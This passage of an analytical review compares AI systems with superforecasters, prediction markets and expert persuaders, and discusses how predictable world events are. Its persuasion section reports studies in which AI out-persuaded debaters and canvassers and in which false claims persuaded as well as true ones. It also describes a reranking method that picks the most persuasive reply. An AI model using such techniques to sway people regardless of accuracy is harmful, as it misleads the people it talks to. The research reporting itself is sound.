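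The people competing against bots in these contests may already have AI help, which would make a tie more likely. According to the review, professionals use language models, and in one experiment it cites, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from prediction sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and often concern one-off events. For market questions, entrants see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due.

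In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead. The best model the Forecasting Research Institute had tested, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that a system built for forecasting was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But this was a backtest, in which the system forecast events whose outcomes were already known. In its review, Metaculus said it distrusts such tests because search results can leak the answers, although the system's developers found leaks in only 1.65% of theirs. On a harder set of prediction-market questions, the system was less accurate than the market. Averaging its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using either alone, so the system's forecasts contained useful information that the market's did not.

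ForecastBench collects forecasts before the outcomes are known. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on the benchmark. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. All of these are well above 0.05, the usual threshold for a significant difference.

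Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above that median in early results. The institute considers the market result more important because dataset questions suit language models, which are especially good at looking up data and working out how often something usually happens.

The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for differences between their questions and later ones. It cautioned that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and that rankings can change as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals also overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

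### Good Judgment's objections

Eight days after the announcement, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied with *Not So Fast*, which argues that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a two-year-old snapshot of forecasts by people working largely alone. The company's superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts as news arrives, and teams have outperformed individuals in experiments. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really dataset questions.

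Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters staying ahead, but its point about the snapshot is fair, and the institute had made it first. The best answer comes from Metaculus, where current professionals who could discuss the questions also scored about the same as the bots. *Not So Fast* had cited Metaculus's contests as showing a large human lead, which was true of the results available in July. In September, Metaculus published the near-tie from its spring contest in Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

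The Metaculus contests answer only part of the objection. They score one forecast per question, taken when the question closes, so they don't test how well people update over several months. They also cover only short periods, which may favour a system that can read all the latest news in a few minutes.

The reply also describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better, according to Good Judgment. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. But when an event happens, a forecast of 100% improves on one of 92% by only 0.0064 in Brier score, so it would take many such decisions to show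 a difference in skill, and the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

### Whether anyone beats the market price

Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) followed this up by comparing 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, since some of the 527 would appear more accurate by chance.

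The entrants did better than this suggests. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price the entrants were shown, but ForecastBench uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. The later price has a Brier score of 0.077, and the earlier one 0.084. On the public leaderboard, 69 of the 273 entries scored better than the earlier price, though some of them may just have been lucky.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a statistically significant lead over the more recent market price. Cassi's average Brier score was 0.0220 below the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 below. Each result would be significant if it were the only one tested. Dominus thinks it is reasonable to treat them that way, because other people had singled out these two entries before the analysis.

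Cassi's higher rank than the superforecasters on market questions is no evidence that it forecasts better than they do. Their scores differ by only 0.0047, while each score is uncertain by about 0.017 either way, and the superforecasters' score is based on just 57 questions.

The same figures weaken the objection that the human baseline is old. On market questions, ForecastBench scores each entry against the market's accuracy on the same questions, so hard questions in 2024 don't count against the people who answered them. Dominus found that adjusting for the different mix of questions changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. The comparison still assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate as more money and more AI have entered the markets, it is unfair to the newer AI systems.

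Copying the market price seems to explain much of weaker models' performance. The Forecasting Research Institute runs its own basic models with and without the price. On its index, where always answering 50% scores 50, the typical model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so these models made it worse on average. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so both seem to have improved on the market price. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some mentioned it in their explanations.

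A startup founder told Alexander that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Large profits don't require better forecasts than the market's on the average question, because a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks most wrong. ForecastBench cannot reward this selectivity.

### Open tournaments

The Metaculus Cup ranks bots and people together. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. Bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the Cup as a contest in which AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters.

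A Cup ranking is weaker evidence than the contests between teams, because it depends on how many questions an entrant answers as well as on accuracy. One of Metaculus's basic bots finished 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Finishing first in a large field also takes some luck. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches.

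A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Watching how the bots work helped change de Neufville's mind. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and de Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. The bots still have some simple faults, such as failing to open web pages that people can read. Fixing these should make the bots more accurate, which is a reason to expect them to beat the best human forecasters, though nobody has yet shown that they do.

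Parity on ordinary questions may not extend to conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these. Experts who spoke to Alexander a year later thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

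### A contest on crowdfunding projects

AI has a much bigger lead over people with business experience in a contest reported in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). The researchers asked people and AI models to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were already raising money, but all had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected every prediction between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and posted them online before the results were known, so neither side could have looked up the answers.

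The models and the human judges all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons, and its choices produced a ranking. The same comparisons were shared among 346 managers, who did three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera, without any technology.

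| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

A correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking, while random guessing averages 0 and gets half the pairs right. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063) because 30 projects are a small sample. Several models in the GPT-5 family also did well, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky model. But the Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI systems, and a small version of Google's Gemma did better than a larger one, which suggests general ability explains only part of a model's score.

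Csaszar and colleagues also tried combining forecasts. Neither groups of forecasters nor teams of people and AI did better than the best model alone.

The contest is good evidence that AI can predict some business outcomes much better than people who have relevant experience. It is weaker evidence about the best forecasters, because the three human participants were MBA students or recent graduates with no known forecasting record, a much lower standard than Metaculus's professionals. They also worked from summaries, without the pictures or the chance to research the market, which a skilled investor might have used well. The Metaculus contests are a closer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting.

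### What would show a lead

The most convincing result would be a live contest in which the whole confidence interval for the bot team's lead is above zero, followed by another with the same outcome. Smaller leads take more questions to detect. If scores varied as much as they did in spring 2026, a contest with about 100 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point lead. For the same chance of detecting a two-point lead, it would take about 650 questions, or more than six such contests.

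The human forecasters would also need to work under good conditions. Good Judgment has proposed a contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts over time, on questions that real decision-makers choose, with every forecast on a public dashboard. If AI clearly won such a contest, it would be hard to attribute the result to an old human baseline or a lack of teamwork among the humans. The institute's new superforecaster round could settle the complaint about the old baseline by having people and current AI systems answer the same questions at the same time.

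Even then, an AI with a two-point lead would assign a probability of only about 71.4% to the actual outcome when the professionals assign 70%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say this difference is too small to count against their prediction.

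## How predictable world events are

How much a small AI lead in forecasting matters depends on how far anyone could outperform professional forecasters. On Metaculus's scale, a two-point lead would be two-thirds of the possible improvement if the limit were three points above the professionals, but only 4% if it were fifty points above them. Nobody has measured this limit directly, so estimates rely on betting markets and analogies with other skills.

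### Finding the limit in a Brier score

The expected Brier score divides into irreducible error, p(1 − p), and the forecaster's own error, (f − p)², where p is the probability that perfect knowledge would give and f is the forecast. The split comes from averaging the two possible scores, (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The irreducible part of the score varies widely by question, from 0.25 for a coin toss to 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. The forecaster's own part grows with the square of the mistake. A forecast 30 points off adds 0.09 to the score, while one 10 points off adds only 0.01. Once forecasters stop making large mistakes, further improvement barely changes their scores.

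A forecaster's long-run score is the sum of the irreducible error, which comes from chance, and the forecaster's own error. Since the forecaster's own error can't be negative, the score is an upper limit on the irreducible error. Superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so chance accounts for at most about 0.081 on those questions. A perfect forecaster would score about the same if the likelier outcome of every question had a 91% chance, but the irreducible error could just as well be 0.07 or 0.02.

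Averaging forecasts can show that some of the error is avoidable, though not how much. Someone who already knew everything knowable could not improve their forecasts by averaging them with anyone else's, so if the average of two forecasters does reliably better than either alone, neither has reached the limit of predictability. This has happened with an AI system and market prices, and small teams of Metaculus bots also did better than the best single bot.

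The limit also depends on what counts as knowable. Someone who had read a general's private messages could forecast a war better than someone who had read only newspapers. For comparing AI with people, the sensible standard is probably everything public at the time. Even by that standard, the limit changes with the date of the forecast, because more becomes knowable as an event such as an election approaches.

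### How little markets gain over simple models

The 2010 study that Daniel Reeves relies on compared prediction markets with very simple methods. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, examined more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. For football, their simplest model gave the home team a 58% chance in every game. A slightly better one also used the teams' recent records:

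chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) / 2

Each win rate covers the team's last 16 games. If the home team had won 12 of its 16 and the visitors 8 of theirs, the model would put the home team's chance of winning at 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 70%. It uses no other information about the game, such as injuries or the weather.

| Method | Typical error in the final points difference | Brier score for the winner |
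|---|---|---|
| Betting markets | 13.3 | 0.21 |
| Average of contestants playing for prizes | 13.4 | 0.22 |
| Home advantage and recent records | 13.7 | 0.22 |
| Home advantage only | 14.5 | 0.24 |

The Brier scores here are the squares of the study's rounded error figures. The markets predicted the points difference only 3% better than the model that used recent records. In baseball, where teams and fans collect far more statistics, the market and the corresponding model had the same error to two decimal places.

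For films, the simple model used the number of screens and the number of web searches in the week before release. A market in film revenues beat it by 6%. Goel and colleagues concluded that a few facts capture nearly all the predictive power in these fields, and that prediction may have severe limits.

The study is good evidence that extra effort brings little improvement, but weaker evidence that the markets were close to the limit. Even the film market typically missed a film's opening revenue by a factor of about 1.9. The study compares only existing methods, so it can't show whether a better forecaster could have reduced that error. Goel and colleagues found that knowing which teams were playing didn't improve on the football market's predictions. That rules out one obvious mistake by the market, but not mistakes that would take a new kind of analysis to find.

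### Whether sport is a special case

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses the study's figures to support the objection that sport is designed to be uncertain. Knowing the most important facts about the game, how good the two teams were, reduced the football error by 0.8 points. Moving from the recent-records model to the market reduced it by a further 0.4 points, half as much.

Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the football comparison on games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one, which made up 37% of the data. The model that used only home advantage did worse on these games, but the markets still beat the recent-records model by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. They also included films because film revenues aren't designed to be uncertain.

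Alexander finds world events more encouraging. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Football markets beat that by about 0.04 and Metaculus's professional forecasters by about 0.13, so by this measure the forecasters have removed about three times as much uncertainty. The easiest sports question might have a 90% favourite, whereas the answer to a question such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month is at least 99% certain.

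This shows that the football figures don't set a limit for politics, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. Forecasters with no skill could produce the same gap if the questions were easy. Suppose one in ten of the events on a list will happen. Someone who answers 10% to every question scores 0.09, which is 0.16 better than always answering 50%, without judging which events are more likely. A fairer comparison would measure the professionals against a simple model of world events, as the 2010 study did for sport.

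In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves says that most things people want to forecast are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. Reeves therefore expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters over the next couple of years. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Reeves thinks forecasting is the exception and that AI will eventually far surpass people at most other things. On this view, a plateau in forecasting would be no more informative about AI in general than its failure to beat people at Candy Land, a children's game of pure luck.

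### The 2026 World Cup

Two tests at the 2026 football World Cup support the view that sport leaves little room for better forecasting. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI models search the web about a day before each of the 104 matches and give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Each forecast's score was the sum of its squared errors on the three outcomes, so lower is better, and giving each outcome an equal chance would score 0.667. The best model scored 0.471 and the betting market 0.469. On a different measure, the log score, two models did very slightly better than the market.

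The four models picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches, and their probabilities closely followed the market's. This was true even of Gemini, which mentioned the odds in only 12% of its forecasts. Three of the models lost money betting against the market, and the fourth made only five such bets.

*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to predict the result of every match at the World Cup. The models were right 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 64.4% for always picking the bookmaker's favourite. They did worst in the last rounds, even though they had the most information by then, after weeks of match reports. Their accuracy was 86.5% in the round of 32, where many matches were lopsided, and 8.3% in the semi-finals, though there were only two semi-finals and the favourite won neither.

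The models did much better on questions about the whole tournament. Each named at least 10 of the 12 group winners, and three of the six picked Spain as champion before the first match. Luck matters less over several games, so a group winner is easier to predict than the result of a single game.

Neither test shows that the market is at the limit. The models could read the odds, so their agreement is weak evidence that independent methods reached the same answer. But they could also read injury reports and tactical analysis for every match, which gave them no measurable advantage.

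### Three estimates of the limit

Alexander uses past improvements in forecasting skill to try to estimate the limit on how well world events can be predicted. The estimates use Metaculus's skill scale, on which Alexander puts professional forecasters at about 35 and a perfect record at about 100. The best human team, Samotsvety, is between 40 and 50.

The lowest estimate assumes that a perfect forecaster would beat the best people by as much as markets beat simple models in the 2010 study. Alexander converts that improvement to a Brier score and then to the Metaculus scale, and gets a limit of 56.

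Another estimate assumes the lead would equal Samotsvety's lead over ordinary superforecasters. If Samotsvety scores 50, its lead is 15 points, and adding another 15 gives 65.

The highest estimate comes from a comparison with chess. Alexander rounds the engines' lead over the best people up to three pawns and takes this to be about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Treating Samotsvety as the champion and the professionals as the grandmasters gives a limit of about 85.

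Alexander then asks what these scores would mean if a prediction market is at 50% and the event happens. The last column of the table shows the same conversion, based on Metaculus's scoring rule.

| Basis of the estimate | Limit | Average forecast, according to Alexander | Average forecast from the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets against simple models | 56 | 54% | 58% |
| Samotsvety against superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 63% |
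| Chess engines against people | 85 | 62% | 77% |

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* sets out that rule, which is the logarithmic one used in the contests between professionals and bots. Alexander assumes that the market's traders fall between the professionals and Samotsvety, at about 42. A forecaster at 85 would lead them by 43 points, and 50% × e^0.43 is 77%. Alexander's figure of 62% also looks too low because a score of 85 is about three quarters of the way from the professionals to a perfect record, while 62% is only a quarter of the way from 50% to certainty.

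The last column is also rough, because Metaculus includes numerical questions in the skill scale and says the scale is only roughly comparable to ordinary scores. Metaculus sets zero at GPT-4o's skill, so the scale compares forecasters with each other but doesn't measure how far any of them is from the limit.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

Alexander calls some of this napkin math and says that it relied increasingly on AI. The result depends heavily on Samotsvety's score of 50, which comes from the team's own track record page. A reviewer suggested that 40 was more realistic, which would reduce the team's lead over the professionals to 5 points and lower the estimate from 65 to 45. The chess estimate is even more sensitive to this score. Alexander reports 85, but adding three times Samotsvety's lead to its own score gives 95 if the team is at 50 and 55 if it is at 40.

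The analogies also have problems. The estimate of 56 may be too low because it rests partly on sport, which Alexander argues is unusually hard to predict. The estimate of 85 may be too high because chess involves no chance. Samotsvety's lead shows that one group improved on another, but the next improvement could be much larger or smaller.

Even the smallest of Alexander's gains would be more useful than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster takes many markets priced at 50% and correctly revises half to 64% and half to 36%. Of the events that happen, 64% will come from the first group and 36% from the second, so the forecaster's average probability for them is 0.64² + 0.36², or 54%. An average of 54% can therefore mean revising every price by 14 points. An average of 62% would mean revising every price by about 25 points, and would cut the Brier score on these questions from 0.25 to about 0.19.

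### Weather, where physics suggests a limit

In theory, weather can be forecast only so far ahead, because forecasts start from measurements of the atmosphere that always contain small errors, and these grow until the forecast is no better than the average for the season. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual two-week limit to a 1966 study, in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days.

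At that rate, errors grow sevenfold in two weeks, and measurements twice as accurate would extend the forecast by five days. If all errors grew this slowly, better measurements could keep extending the forecast indefinitely. The limit is supposed to be absolute because errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow much faster and then spread to larger ones, so halving a small enough error might extend the forecast by only minutes.

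Later simulations raised the limit only a little, to between 15 and 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics. Vonich and Hakim tested the limit on real weather with GraphCast, a machine-learned forecasting model. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a date in 2020 and compared it with what had happened. They then worked out which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and ran the forecast again with those changes. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast.

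Over 732 starting times, the adjustments cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 longer runs, the adjusted forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses data on the weather that followed. The adjustments may also correct GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The results apply only to large weather systems, since this version of GraphCast works on a coarse grid.

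Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors always ruined forecasts within two weeks, no starting state should lead to an accurate forecast so far ahead. The large-scale atmosphere may be less sensitive to small disturbances than people thought. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, in which the two-week limit applies to predicting the atmosphere's complete state, and a forecast that leaves out the fastest-changing patterns can stay accurate for longer. But only the GraphCast experiments support the longer limit so far.

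### Why politics has no equivalent

To estimate how far ahead weather can be predicted, scientists can start two simulations from almost the same state and see how quickly they diverge. Nobody has equations that would do this for a parliament or a war. The starting state would have to include people's private intentions, which nobody can measure the way they measure air pressure. Forecasts can also change political events, though they don't change the weather. For example, a candidate's supporters may stay home because they read a forecast that victory is certain.

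*Prediction and explanation in social systems*, an article in *Science*, calls for a better account of the theoretical limits to prediction in complex social systems, so that people know what to expect. Without such an account, it is hard to tell whether a plateau in accuracy means that forecasters have reached the limit or only that they all use similar methods.

Politics is also unlikely to have a single limit on predictability. A country's population five years from now is fairly predictable, while the date of a coup may not be predictable a week ahead. The World Cup and weather results also suggest that broad outcomes are easier to predict than particular ones. So if AI becomes better than people at forecasting, it may do so on only some kinds of question.

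### What the next two years could show

The best models have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. If the best bots are now level with the professionals, the same pace would put them about 11 points ahead after one year and 22 after two. When the professionals gave 70% to what happened, the bots would typically give 78% after one year and 87% after two. Leads of this size would be obvious in a contest of 100 questions.

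A lead of 22 points would also take the bots from 35 to about 57, just above the lowest of Alexander's three limits. Two more years of steady progress would show that this limit is too low, but not which of the other two, 65 or 85, is right. If the average lead over several contests stayed within two or three points of zero, that would be strong evidence of a plateau.

Progress in forecasting has to slow eventually. On ForecastBench, the best models' Brier scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, a system that matched the superforecasters' 0.081 would reach a perfect score of 0 in about five years, which is impossible if chance plays any part in events. The score at which improvement slows would help estimate the irreducible error, though the Forecasting Research Institute has warned that the last improvements may simply be the hardest to make.

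A tie could also persist because professionals use AI tools and improve along with the bots. Ruling this out would require some human teams to work without AI, or with only the simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Running an old model on each year's questions would be an unreliable control, because models forecast worse as their training data ages.

If the bots did level off, further tests could help show whether they had reached the limit of what anyone can predict. At that limit, different systems would give nearly the same probabilities without reading one another's forecasts or the market price. Averaging their forecasts, or giving them ten times as long to research, would not improve accuracy. If either still helped, the plateau would be due to current methods.

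Forecasting tests need many questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a perfect forecaster loses a 50-question tournament 24% of the time to one whose forecasts contain random errors. The tests also need more long-term questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench's results so far come disproportionately from short-term and dataset-based questions.

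Contests could also borrow a method from weather forecasting and measure how far ahead each side can forecast accurately. If AI systems were as accurate three months before an event as professionals were one month before it, they would have a two-month lead, which testers could measure without knowing the limit. Contests over the next two years can produce such results for events weeks or months away, but not for questions about the 2030s.

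## Persuasion: AI against debaters and canvassers

In text conversations, AI now changes people's minds more than the best human persuaders that researchers have tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. AI beat every group of human persuaders, including world championship debaters and professional fundraisers. Persuasion and forecasting were the two fields in which Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to have little advantage over trained people.

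### How the experiments worked

The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a stance on three scales from 0 to 100, and the average was their attitude score. The website then randomly paired each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a control AI that chatted about a nonpolitical topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the stance again.

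A persuader's effect is the difference in final scores between participants who talked to that persuader and the control group, adjusted mainly for starting scores and the issue. For example, if two groups start at 50, and one ends at 62 after talking to a persuader while the other ends at 51 after the control chat, the effect is 11 percentage points. AI's effect averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments.

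The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to argue from facts and evidence.

| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Recruited online | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Won a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
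| Coached debaters | 43 | Elite debaters who also used a coaching tool | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations each, and a week to prepare | 5.9 |

The experts chose their issues and researched them in advance. They had good reason to try hard, because they competed for bonuses of £1,000 and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour.

Until the second experiment, the debaters had no feedback on how persuasive they were. The coaching tool then let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Coaching may have reduced the gap by about two points, more than the table suggests, because the uncoached debaters were 6.0 points behind when compared only with the AI models in their own experiment.

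No individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than AI. Hackenburg and colleagues detected no differences in skill among the elite debaters, and within the human groups overall, persuaders' effects had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. Even someone three standard deviations above the average debater would be about two points better, less than half of AI's lead. Each debater had about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person precisely, but a few exceptional persuaders would probably have widened the spread.

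AI's lead suggests that this small spread among the best people reflects a shared human limit, well below the highest level possible. Before the AI results, the spread could have looked like a sign that they were near that level.

### Holding AI to human speed and length

AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. To find out how much these differences mattered, the researchers limited some of the AI persuaders in the second experiment to the debaters' speed and length.

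Delaying the messages was easy, but the models didn't keep reliably to a word limit. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length (51 words by this count), M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. A model that had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations would get a new target of (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words.

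The slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds, and its effect was 4.2 points smaller than the unrestricted AI's. The coached debaters trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points, which put them about level with the slowed one.

AI's advantage most likely comes from making more factual claims. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between people and AI. When the AI was slowed, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell by only 7.

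But the experiment randomised speed and length, not the number of claims. Long, fast messages may also leave people less time to think of objections. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) separates some of these causes. In that study, AI argued with Americans about conspiracy theories they believed. Roughly halving the length of its messages did not detectably weaken the effect, but telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoning did. A single tailored message could also replace the conversation.

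The two results are compatible. Costello and colleagues halved the length of the messages, while the debater experiment cut it by about four fifths, and a message half as long may still contain the most important facts. The Costello study was also too small to reliably detect a loss of less than about half the effect.

### Whether volume counts as skill

The tie means AI was about as persuasive per word as a coached debater. If skill means choosing the best thing to say in fifty words, these experiments don't show that AI is more skilled. But typing faster would not have been enough for the debaters to produce 37 relevant claims about a policy. That also takes broad knowledge, which is surely part of being persuasive, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of speed.

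The chat rules may also have made the human persuaders look worse. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser with a file of prepared answers might have done better, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow people simple tools of this kind in forecasting.

An earlier study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared messages of 150 to 250 words by 24 language models and by human researchers. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the researchers, who had time to write. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones, but it fits the idea that AI's lead comes largely from live conversation. In chess, by contrast, engines are far ahead even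 of people who have hours to think.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader relied more on human warmth, through stories, the participant's values or open questions, than on information. These conversations were no more persuasive than those based on information, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

In the debater experiments, true and false claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, thinks it is good news for human reasonableness that facts are what persuade people, but these results make that less reassuring.

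### Canvassers and real donations

The canvassers in the third experiment had much more practice than the debaters at persuading strangers, but they did no better. They moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and AI moved attitudes by nearly twice as much.

AI that beats human experts at changing attitudes won't necessarily beat them at changing behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group. But the methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling the models to use information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of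 eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

The fourth experiment with human persuaders therefore used real money. Its 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus, talked with either a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or the control AI, and could then give any part of the bonus to the charity. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

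People gave about 7 pence more than the control group after talking to a canvasser, and about 21 pence more after talking to the AI. The AI's lead was 14.7 points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). In the first version of the paper, which Import AI (2026) covered in June, the lead was 10.8 points. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

This is stronger evidence than a change on a rating scale, because the participants gave up money. But the amount was small and they had only just received it, and typing to strangers is probably not most canvassers' best way of raising money.

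### Where the gains shrink

The study of single messages also measured how persuasiveness changes with model size. If it rose with the logarithm of size, a model ten times larger would be about 2.9 points more persuasive. The best-fitting curve was flatter and predicted a gain of less than one point over the largest models of the time. One reason may be that larger models had improved mostly by writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did perfectly.

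Conversations leave more room for improvement. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. The table shows the gain from each change, and most of the starting points come from Hackenburg and colleagues' final manuscript.

| Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) |
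|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same method, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
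| Information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second model picked one. This method made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, but it helped leading models much less, perhaps because their replies were more alike.

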